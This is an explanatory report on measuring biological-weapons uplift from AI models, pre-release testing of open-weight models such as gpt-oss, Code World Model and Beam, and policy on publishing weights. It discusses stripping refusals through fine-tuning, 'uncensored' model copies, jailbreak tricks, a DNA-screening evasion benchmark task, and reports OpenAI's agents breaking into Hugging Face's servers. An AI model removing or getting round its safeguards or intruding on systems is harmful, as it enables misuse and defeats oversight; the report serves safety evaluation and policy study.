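Experts sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as comparable to those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons. Good instructions can add little if people can find equivalent ones by searching, or if they cannot use them to make a better plan.

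The radiological result matters because WMDP and the other public knowledge tests leave that subject out. It still needs replication. If researchers test four domains separately at the usual 5% level and make no adjustment, they have about a 19% chance of at least one false positive. The finding also concerns a pre-release model, and Amazon used the result when deciding on safeguards.

### Anthropic's planning trials

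Anthropic has run trials in which novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues say the trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models showed notable uplift, and that this result contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Gupta and colleagues report gains of 2.53-fold with Opus 4 and 1.70-fold with Sonnet 4.

Ho and Berg reported that participants with only internet access scored 25% in one Anthropic trial. If the control group scored 25%, these gains correspond to scores of about 63% with Opus 4 and 43% with Sonnet 4. These multiples depend heavily on the control group's score. If the control group had scored 5%, the same 38-point gain with Opus 4 would have produced a score more than eight times as high as the control group's.

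Zhang and colleagues describe earlier uplift studies as extremely small, some with 8 to 10 participants. With so few people, one unusually able or persistent participant can change a group's average considerably. The gains are evidence that the Claude 4 models helped people write better plans, but the exact multiples are uncertain, and the trials did not test whether anyone could carry out the plans.

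### Reflection AI's 20-person trial

Reflection AI recruited people without scientific training to test a version of Beam from shortly before its release. Participants had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus, using only an assigned model whose name the company concealed. An expert graded the plans with a rubric designed by Nemesys Insights. Fourteen weighted criteria made up 80% of the score, and the rest depended on how far through the sequence of stages the plan succeeded.

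The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. The median was zero in both groups, because nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the Kimi average would fall to about 1.1.

Reflection AI describes this as evidence of a slight relative safety advantage for Beam, but acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant. The evidence is very weak, because only three people scored above zero, two with Kimi and one with Beam. If the models made no difference, chance would put at least two of those three people in the Kimi group half of the time.

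Beam's lower score could also reflect its refusals. On BioTIER, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%. Since users of an open-weight model can weaken its refusals, comparing the two models with refusals removed would be more relevant.

The company also concludes that neither model offers material biological uplift to novices. The trial cannot establish this because it had no control group working without a model, but the scores give the conclusion some support. Scores cannot fall below zero, so a group that averages 0.4 with a model cannot have gained more than 0.4 points on average from using it, whatever a control group would have scored. For most participants, any help was too small to affect their scores.

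Averages and medians are a poor guide when the concern is rare successes. One Kimi user in ten produced a plan that met a substantial part of the rubric, but the trial had no control group, so it can't show whether that person would have done as well with a search engine. No Beam user came close to that score, but with only ten people, that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about one in four. The safest conclusion is that most untrained people get little from either model in five hours, and that the trial is too small to measure how often someone gets more.

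### Comparing uplift with model size or test score

To find out whether larger models help people more, researchers would need to randomly assign people to models of different sizes, preferably from one family, and to a control group. They could then plot uplift against model size to see whether practical help grows as steadily as WMDP scores do. They could also plot uplift against each model's score on a test such as VCT to see whether the test predicts uplift.

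The two large studies from February 2026 measured the effect of having good models, but did not compare stronger models with weaker ones. Zhang and colleagues let participants choose among models and combine them, and Hong and colleagues gave their whole model group access to the leading systems.

Anthropic's trials of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 come closer, because they compare two models of the same generation. Opus, the more capable line, produced the larger gain. But Anthropic does not publish the models' sizes, and two small trials cannot establish a trend.

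Reflection AI's trial also compares two models, but their test scores do not closely match the trial result. Beam and Kimi K3 scored almost the same on practical virology (52.0% and 50.5%) and human pathogens (61.0% and 60.0%), but Kimi led by about ten points on molecular biology and advanced research problems. A difference in uplift between them could come from Kimi's wider knowledge, Beam's refusals or one exceptional participant.

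A laboratory trial of this question would have to be very large if it measured how many people complete the whole core sequence. Suppose 6.6% of people succeeded without a model, a small model multiplied that rate by 1.42 and a large one doubled it. Detecting the difference between the two models' effects would take nearly 1,200 people in each group. Researchers would need fewer people if they chose tasks that about half of novices complete, such as cell culture, or counted the steps each person finishes.

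As a cheaper first test, researchers could take the participants' questions from the transcripts of Hong and colleagues' trial, put them to models of several sizes, and have experts check the advice. This would show whether larger models make fewer of the mistakes that held novices back, but researchers would still need a new trial to find out whether novices succeed more often as a result.

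## How developers tested models before publishing the weights

Nobody yet knows how much practical help a given test score represents, but developers still have to decide whether to publish their models' weights. Some explain the decision in a report, which shows how they interpret the scores.

OpenAI, Meta and Reflection AI each published a biological assessment of an open-weight model. All three decided to release their models, but they reached that decision in different ways.

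| | OpenAI, gpt-oss | Meta, Code World Model | Reflection AI, Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | About 120 billion | 32 billion | 501 billion (23 billion active) |
| Version tested | Refusals removed, biology skills trained further | Safeguards in place | Safeguards in place |
| Compared with | A closed model and three open-weight ones | Three open-weight models | Twelve open-weight models |
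| Absolute danger threshold | Yes, judged through the closed model | No, judged by comparison | No, judged by comparison |
| Outside involvement | SecureBio helped run four tests | Outside experts helped write two tests | Outside experts helped design and mark a human trial |

### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI deliberately trained a dangerous version of it. Wallace and colleagues explain that developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated harm from how often the released model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are a poor guide to harm when attackers can retrain the model, so the researchers tried to measure the most a skilled attacker could get from it. They did not publish the altered weights.

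The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained a nearly finished version of gpt-oss to answer requests it would have refused, and also trained it on biology problems while it had access to a web browser. The model refused almost no unsafe requests afterward and kept its general abilities.

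On a test that requires long written answers about the stages of a biological attack, the release version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. The worst-case version scored higher than experts, who score about 20%. An ordinary assessment of the release version could therefore have badly understated the model's ability. The researchers attribute most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and to browsing, so much of the ability was already available to anyone who could get past the refusals.

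The worst-case version was weaker at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and it stayed below expert level even after extra training aimed at that weakness. OpenAI also built a troubleshooting test from 52 procedures that scientists with doctorates had used in their own work. The procedures were not available online, which reduces the risk that the model had seen the answers in training.

To judge danger from these scores, OpenAI needed a threshold. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines "High" biological capability as meaningful help that lets novices create known biological threats, beyond what they could do without the model. Wallace and colleagues did not test this on novices. They used o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High, as a reference point:

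worst-case gpt-oss ≤ o3 < High

OpenAI also removed o3's refusals so they would not lower its scores. On OpenAI's biology tests, the worst-case gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and scored lower on everything else. On SecureBio's four knowledge tests, the two models were about equal on average. The claim that gpt-oss did not exceed o3 is therefore only roughly true. The claim that o3 was below High depends on OpenAI's earlier judgement, and the margin may have been small. In July 2025, OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High in biology.

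OpenAI also asked what gpt-oss would add to existing open-weight models. The worst-case version was clearly better than DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking on the new troubleshooting test, but at least one of these models came close to it on OpenAI's other biology tests. On SecureBio's tests, it scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not substantially advance what open-weight models could do. They say this conclusion contributed to the decision to publish.

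The comparison probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI gave the extra training only to its own model. Let *s* be a model's score in an ordinary test and *g* the further gain that a determined user could get by altering the model. Then:

true difference = (*s*ₙₑᵥᵥ + *g*ₙₑᵥᵥ) − (*s*ₒₗd + *g*ₒₗd)

OpenAI included *g* for gpt-oss but mostly left it out for the older models. This favoured gpt-oss, so if its measured lead was small, its real lead was probably even smaller.

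The comparison with the High threshold is less certain. The researchers acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a well-resourced attacker might get more capability out of gpt-oss than they did. They also treat the assessment as one input to the release decision, alongside factors such as threat models and available safeguards.

### Meta's comparison with larger models

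Code World Model is a 32-billion-parameter model for writing and reasoning about code. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, dated May 2026, Meta compares the model with three open-weight models, two of them from other developers. The table shows accuracy on the public tests and SecureBio's tests.

| Test | Code World Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
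| WMDP biology | 78.1% | 86.4% | 83.2% | 86.3% |
| WMDP chemistry | 64.6% | 76.5% | 65.9% | 73.3% |
| MBCT, molecular biology | 32.7% | 41.8% | 38.5% | 47.4% |
| VCT, virology, text questions only | 23.8% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 40.7% |
| HPCT, human pathogens | 31.2% | 39.4% | 33.2% | 48.1% |
| BioLP-Bench, errors in procedures | 17.7% | 15.9% | 12.5% | 25.0% |

Code World Model came last on every test except BioLP-Bench. It also came last on two private tests that Meta built with outside experts, which use safer organisms as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Meta concluded that publishing the model was unlikely to add meaningfully to biological or chemical risk, rated the risk "moderate" under its own framework, and released the weights.

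Qwen3-Coder has 480 billion parameters in total, 15 times as many as Code World Model, and scored 5.1 points higher on WMDP biology. This is close to the gap of about 6 points expected from the 2025 comparison across developers, in which accuracy rose by 5.2 points for each tenfold increase in size. But Code World Model did better on BioLP-Bench, and gpt-oss beat Qwen3-Coder on all six tests with about a quarter of its parameters, so size alone did not determine the ranking.

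Meta did not train a worst-case version. Its report assumes that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, and leaves this kind of testing for future assessments. That assumption is a weak reason to rely on a model's refusals, because a non-expert can download a copy from which someone else has removed them. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, said in an interview published by RAND that her team tested several open-weight models in a recent study and found removing their safeguards "pretty trivial and low-cost".

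Even so, testing with safeguards in place probably had little effect on Meta's result, because Code World Model refused none of the WMDP questions and rarely refused questions on the other tests. Meta did not test how much further training in biology would raise the model's scores. To overtake gpt-oss on VCT or HPCT, Code World Model would have to gain about 17 points more from such training than gpt-oss did. That seems unlikely because Code World Model is much smaller, and smaller models can store fewer rare facts, but nobody has tried it.

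A search tool might narrow the gap more easily. Meta gave the models scientific papers and a tool for searching them, then asked questions that each depended on a particular paper. Scores rose sharply, and Code World Model did about as well as Qwen3-Coder. The report warns that good tools can hide differences between models.

### Whether Beam's top score fits the "immaterial" finding

Reflection AI concluded that Beam's contribution to biological weapons capability was "immaterial" compared with what open-weight models already offered. But Beam scored highest of the 13 models on HPCT, the human pathogens test.

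The two claims are compatible because Beam's lead was tiny. Over three runs of the 100-question test, Beam's 61% corresponds to 183 correct answers out of 300, and the 60.7% scored by GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, corresponds to 182. One way to measure what Beam adds is the improvement it makes to the best score already available:

added capability = max(0, Beam's score − best existing score)

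This is 0.3 points on HPCT. It is zero on the other three SecureBio knowledge tests and on WMDP chemistry, because at least one existing model scored higher.

Beam also did comparatively badly on two DNA tasks from ABC-Bench, ranking eleventh on both. In the fragment-design task, it succeeded in 82.1% of completed attempts, while three models succeeded every time. The other task tests whether a model could get around DNA suppliers' checks. Beam averaged 27.9% on it, against 46.2% for Kimi K3. Counting only the best of three attempts at each sequence raised Beam's score to 51.6% and its rank to fifth. Its average therefore understates what a persistent user could get from it, although each task used only ten sequences.

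Refusals could have lowered Beam's scores more than those of other models. Beam took the tests with its safety training in place, and refusals on HPCT counted as wrong answers. Reflection AI did not count HPCT refusals separately. On World-Class Biology, Beam refused 4.9% of questions, the second-highest rate in the group. If it refused the same share of HPCT questions and would have answered them as well as the rest, its HPCT score without refusals would be about 64% instead of 61% (61 / 0.951).

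A 100-question test would still be too small to establish a lead of 3 or 4 points. But the lead shows that comparing models with their safeguards in place can make one that refuses often look safer than its rivals, because ordinary testing leaves out the gain *g* from altering a model, which is larger for a model that refuses often. OpenAI's method tended to exaggerate what gpt-oss added, whereas Reflection AI's could understate what Beam adds, because its biological assessment does not include a worst-case version like the one OpenAI trained.

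A model that is cheaper to run could also add to the risk, even if it only matches its rivals in knowledge, because more people could use it. Wallace and colleagues list ease of running and retraining a model among the risk factors that test scores don't measure. Reflection AI says that running Beam takes a quarter to a third as much computation as running many comparable models. Beam is still too large for a typical home computer, though, since its weights alone take up about 250 gigabytes at four bits per parameter.

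Reflection AI gave Beam a biological risk rating of "Limited", which under its framework means that a model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. It based the rating on the test scores, its 20-person trial, an outside evaluation and the practical barriers to misuse. The company says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. Beam's top score does not contradict the rating, but because the rating only compares Beam with similar models, Beam could qualify as "Limited" even if every model in the group could help a novice make a weapon.

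### Releases with little published testing

Many developers test less thoroughly than these three, or publish less about their testing. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes evaluation practices suited to the particular risks of open-weight models and reviews 37 families of such models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four of the practices checked, and most met none.

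For some of the largest Chinese developers, the available evidence is old or comes from other organisations. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no information on whether DeepSeek or Alibaba had run biological risk tests, but both have released newer models since. Reflection AI's comparison includes scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, but Reflection AI is a competitor, and its scores cannot show what the developers knew when they decided to publish.

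GLM-5.2 has had more outside scrutiny. Z.ai published its weights on 16 June 2026, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) completed an assessment 22 days later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) says it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, with overall ability similar to GPT-5.2, a closed OpenAI model from December 2025. CAISI also notes that Z.ai reported no results from safeguard tests. Z.ai may have run such tests without publishing them.

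For biology, CAISI used a private set of sensitive questions and measured how often GLM-5.2 answered and in how much detail. It answered more often than the US models tested, but less often than the other Chinese models. Known tricks for getting past refusals often made its answers less detailed. CAISI did not measure whether the answers were correct, so the results reflect the model's willingness to help more than its ability.

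CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusal training intact and the US models with the extra filters used in their public versions. This fairly compares what an ordinary user would encounter, but it is not a worst-case test. CAISI describes its results as a lower bound because users can remove an open-weight model's refusals.

The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which draws on a TechCrunch report. SaferAI judged GLM-5.2's ability in both fields to be only a few months behind that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Claude refused so many hacking tasks that SaferAI could not complete that test.

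The two assessments may differ because they framed their requests differently. In CAISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions but never refused to develop an exploit when the task did not mention a malicious purpose. SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks may likewise have looked like legitimate research. In Reflection AI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused at most 35.9% of the high-risk requests in *BioTIER*, a result between those of the other two assessments.

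The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has also tested open-weight models on hacking tasks, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares their results with those of closed models.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai tested the 320-billion-parameter model with selected security partners before publishing it. GLM-5.3 also had the highest WMDP chemistry score in Reflection AI's comparison, but Z.ai gave hacking ability as the reason for the delay.

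An outside assessment can influence a release only if the developer sees it beforehand. OpenAI had SecureBio's results for gpt-oss before it published the weights. CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2 came after the model was available to download. Z.ai could still add filters to the version on its own servers, but not to copies that people run themselves.

### Whether the leading open-weight models would pass OpenAI's test

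OpenAI argued in 2025 that even a worst-case version of gpt-oss was no more dangerous than a closed model below its High threshold. The leading open-weight models of 2026 might not meet that standard. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 equal to GPT-5.2 in overall ability, and OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology five months before it released GPT-5.2. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 on biology tasks, and *BioTIER* reports that OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as High in biology and chemistry.

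This evidence is indirect because overall ability can differ from biological ability, and none of these comparisons measured help to novices, which is what the threshold concerns. A more direct test would be to give GLM-5.2 the same worst-case training as gpt-oss, then compare it with o3 and ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI placed on opposite sides of the threshold. The conclusion would still depend on whether OpenAI classified those two models correctly.

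RAND's Guerra also found the open-weight models in her team's study "quite comparable" to frontier models in capability. She stresses that getting information from a model is only one small step towards an attack, and thinks the risk of the whole process is very hard to test. A model could therefore cross a developer's capability threshold without giving most people a realistic route to a weapon.

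The comparisons that Meta and Reflection AI used would not reveal that open-weight models had crossed such a threshold, and Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could cross it even if each added little. The baseline for these comparisons has already risen. The best existing open-weight model scored 48.1% on HPCT in Meta's assessment and 60.7% in Reflection AI's, although the companies may have used different editions of the test. A new model scoring 60% would have clearly exceeded the best existing score in Meta's comparison but not in Reflection AI's.

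## Arguments and rules on publishing capable models

In the summer of 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration considered acting against open models, and dozens of technology companies signed a letter urging it not to restrict them. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply that accepted much of the letter but disputed its claims about safety.

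### The case for caution

The argument for holding back the most capable models rests on four premises:

1. Hazardous knowledge rises with scale, so later open models will have more of it.
2. Safeguards on published weights do not hold against someone who wants to remove them.
3. Nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.
4. Some developers already think their closed models need special biological safeguards, and open models of similar ability would lack them.

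If all four hold, a developer should not publish such a model without good evidence that it would be safe after someone removed its refusals.

There is strong evidence that larger models recall more facts, but much weaker evidence that they give more practical help. Model size barely predicted troubleshooting scores, and the one large laboratory trial was inconclusive. We can expect larger open models to know more dangerous biology, but we don't know how much more they would help anyone use it.

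There is better evidence that safeguards fail. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* describes tests of more than 130 models by Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit. Open and closed models scored about the same, but every model modified to stop refusing requests failed. This modification lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's score from 97 out of 100 to about 3. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, hosted more than 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards. The test scores measure whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether anyone could act on the answer.

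People also get past the safeguards on closed models, but the developer can notice and respond. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned the accounts and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. The developer of an open model might never learn of such use. Filtering hazardous knowledge out of the training data can still give an open model some protection, because a user cannot recover missing knowledge just by switching off refusals.

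Even the companies that signed the July letter accept that a developer loses control of published weights. This matters less for very large models. A model with two trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte even at four bits per parameter, so most people will use it through a hosting company, which could monitor requests even though the developer cannot. The loss of control also matters less once better models are available. Publication is still irreversible, though, and a developer that waits can publish later.

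The fourth premise depends on where developers set their capability thresholds. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for models at the High level, which could help novices create known threats. The higher Critical level covers models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human intervention, and it requires safeguards even during development. Anthropic similarly has separate thresholds for helping people with basic technical training make known chemical and biological weapons and for helping with novel ones.

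Anthropic and OpenAI add safeguards when they cannot rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic applied stricter protection to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High two months later. Both companies described these steps as precautions. Safeguards have since increased. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* reports that Anthropic's Fable passes most biology and chemistry requests to the older Opus 4.8, which Anthropic considers safer in those subjects. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also vet users who want access to advanced capabilities.

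These decisions show that experienced developers cannot rule out the danger, but they do not show that it is real. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the newspaper that scientists have not reached a consensus on the level of risk. Companies that sell access to closed models also have a commercial reason to stress the risks of open ones, but the concern is not limited to them. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* quotes Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at Tencent, which also publishes models, as saying he expects models' biological ability to reach a harmful level soon.

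Together, the premises make a good case for testing a model with its safeguards removed before publishing it, but a weaker case for banning publication, because the link between knowledge and harm is uncertain. Anthropic asks for something close to this. Amodei wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for biological, cyber and alignment risks. He opposes a ban on open weights as a category and calls models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also points out that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

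### The case for release

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the text of the July letter. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatory companies by 2 August, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI, which joined later. Reflection AI also signed.

The signatories say that outsiders can examine open models, find their weaknesses and develop safeguards for them. Much of the evidence on hazardous knowledge supports this. Dombrowski and colleagues needed the weights of Llama and Qwen to measure what those models could do without refusals, and the unlearning experiments altered open models directly. Such research needs some capable open models, though not necessarily the most capable ones. Amodei doubts that openness makes safeguards easier to develop overall, and thinks it at least as likely to make them harder to develop.

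Privacy is a more everyday benefit, since a hospital that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patient records to another company. The signatories add that customers can adapt an open model to their needs and avoid depending on one supplier. But they also recommend keeping frontier-scale capability for frontier problems and using efficient, specialised models for everything else. If smaller models serve most organisations well, most of these benefits would remain even if developers delayed publishing the largest models.

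Open weights also let any company with servers offer the same model, so hosts compete and prices fall towards the cost of computing. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* gives this as the main reason Chinese models have succeeded, and describes them as the global default for developers who want weights they can download. Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or hosting and would profit from wider use, though their argument could still be right. Advocates of restriction also face a practical difficulty, because American rules alone would leave the leading Chinese models available.

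The argument from defence concerns computer security, where the signatories say defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and respond to threats. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the company tried to reverse-engineer the attack using advanced closed models. According to CBS News, the models' safeguards misclassified this work as an attempted exploit and blocked it, so the company turned to open-weight models instead.

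The letter does not mention biology, where defence may work differently. A company can often repair a software flaw and distribute the fix within days. Amodei expects biology to favour the attacker, because capable models might quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons with widely available materials, whereas defending against them would take years even in the best case. His claim that defence is slow has better support, since vaccinating a population took a long time even during the COVID-19 emergency. His claim that an attack could be developed quickly is much less certain, given how many novices failed at harmless versions of the work. Amodei says that testing should answer the question.

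Open models can also contribute to biological defence. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers used protein language models during the pandemic to predict how the virus might escape immunity and to speed up vaccine work. Vetted access to closed models could provide some of the same help, but it would take longer to reach laboratories that have not yet been vetted.

Defenders of release also argue that the knowledge is available elsewhere, in scientific papers, through search engines and from closed models. Keeping weights private does not prevent misuse. The Irish Times describes University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, most of which are closed systems, for purposes that included designing explosive devices. The argument is stronger for facts that anyone can look up than for troubleshooting, where a model may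 supply an answer that no web page contains.

The last part of the case concerns the physical barriers to making a weapon. Guerra, of RAND, says that an attacker would still have to obtain materials, design, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Someone who cannot complete those steps gains little from better advice, and a state with its own weapons programme already has experts. Published models should therefore help people in between the most, those who have some skill and access to materials but lack specific knowledge. Researchers know little about how many such people exist or want to cause harm, and trials that recruit novices do not measure how much a model would help this middle group.

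### Comparing each release with the last

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) applied the marginal-risk test to open weights in a 2024 report, comparing open models with closed models and other existing technology. Meta and Reflection AI used a narrower version when they compared their own models with other open-weight models.

The test has an obvious attraction. If a new model is no more capable than one already free to download, blocking it would lose its benefits without making anyone safer. The trouble is that each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next. If *r*₀ is the initial danger and every release raises it by a fraction *g*, then after *n* releases:

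*rₙ* = *r*₀(1 + *g*)*ⁿ*

In a hypothetical example, 10 in every 1,000 motivated people could complete some dangerous task with the best open model available today. A regulator approves any release that raises this number by no more than 20%. If each release raises it by the full 20%, the number reaches 12 after the first release, about 21 after the fourth and about 62 after the tenth. Every release passes, even though the number has grown sixfold. A cap on the total at twice the starting level would have blocked the fourth release.

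Imprecise tests make the problem worse. On a 100-question test, a five-point rise is well within the margin of error. If six developers in turn each released a model five points better than the best existing one, each could truthfully report no clear increase, though the true score would have risen by 30 points.

Supporters of the marginal test reply that a fixed baseline blames each newcomer for what others have already published. In the invented example, suppose an eleventh developer produces a model exactly as capable as the tenth. It would fail the cap, but stopping it would not reduce the danger at all. They can also argue that holding back a somewhat better model only buys time:

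added harm ≈ (yearly harm with the new model − yearly harm without it) × years until someone else publishes an equal

If a rival would publish an equally capable model in four months, the first developer is responsible only for the extra harm done in about those four months. This is a good argument for a single developer that cannot influence the others. But the rival may be reasoning the same way, and then both treat a release as inevitable when they could have avoided it.

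A government, or a group of developers able to act together, can influence the whole series of releases and should also ask whether the total risk has passed an acceptable level. The two tests can be used together, as when Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss both with existing open models and with a closed model that OpenAI had placed below High. A fixed limit is harder to apply once published models have exceeded it. Refusing one more release then does little, and reducing the danger depends more on measures outside the models, such as controls on materials.

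### How long a lead closed models have

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The estimate is for general capability, based on many kinds of test, and does not measure biology separately.

The biological lag could be longer if open-weight developers filter their data or build smaller models that retain fewer obscure facts. It could be shorter in practice, because users can remove an open model's refusals, while the best closed models still redirect or block biological requests. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind leading closed models on dual-use biology, which suggests that the two lags are similar, but this is only one assessment of one model.

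OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025. If open-weight models lag by four months, they matched that model's general capability in about November 2025, more than a year ago. They may not meet OpenAI's definition of High, but developers and governments cannot assume they still have time to prepare for open models that do.

The lag is a warning period for later, more dangerous capabilities. In four months, testers could examine a closed model, tell DNA suppliers what to look for and advise other developers. That is too short a time to develop, make and distribute a vaccine, and too short for most legislatures to pass a law.

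Policy could also lengthen or shorten the lag. Amodei argues that Chinese developers stay within a few months of the frontier partly through distillation, training their models on the outputs of American ones, and he wants governments to deter industrial-scale distillation. Microsoft and the other signatories defend distillation as a widely used technique and want legal action limited to unlawful copying. A longer lag would give defenders more time, though neither position deals much with biology directly.

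### How laws use size and compute

Legislators who want capable models tested need a criterion for which models to cover. Parameter count and training compute are convenient because a developer knows both before the model is tested.

| Rule | Trigger | Main consequence | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the European Commission | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Same duties as closed models above the line, lighter duties below it |
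| US executive order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government | Covered |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Public reports on safety and risk | Covered |
| China's draft export rules, 2026 | At least 10²⁶ FLOP, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a global top-10 ranking | Export licence | Exempt once public |

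The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above its compute threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. Open models are exempt from several documentation duties, but only below the threshold. The AI Act does not forbid publishing weights. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its compute, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

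Someone who alters an open model may also become responsible for it under the Act. The Commission's guidance of July 2025 suggests that this happens when the alteration uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so a person who does it would usually not have these duties under the guidance.

The US federal government has moved away from compute rules. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report on their largest models and asked for the NTIA study. The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

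The AI Diffusion Rule, an export rule from the last days of the Biden administration, controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP but did not control published weights. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department formally rescinded it in a rule issued on 15 November 2026 that instead restricts remote use of advanced chips.

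The strongest federal action against particular models has targeted closed ones. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a directive of 12 June that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for all customers. If the weights had been published, Anthropic could not have turned the models off for people who had already downloaded them.

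In August the administration planned a voluntary review of advanced models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the plan would leave out open models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) specified that the reported exemption was for open-weight models from American companies, and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. If the review is meant to catch dangerous models before release, it exempts the models that most need checking beforehand.

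The latest federal arrangements also depend on companies' cooperation. Leading developers signed an accord with President Trump in September. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report of 4 December, says they promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The companies want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 and assess compliance.

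The government has little capacity to check models itself. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that CAISI, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and has stopped publishing its research. A compulsory licence for weights could also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and that any licensing system should include free-speech protections in case they do.

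China published its draft in October 2026. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), developers would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any of the three triggers. Technology that has entered the public domain, for example through open-source release, would be exempt. The draft would also prohibit exporting techniques for genetically modifying disease-causing microbes to make them more dangerous, but that entry covers laboratory technology, not language models.

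The exemption leaves the status of a first release unclear. Developers have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, and the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) suggests that the question may refer to open-source publication, and notes that developers have a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. In early December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the measures as a proposal.

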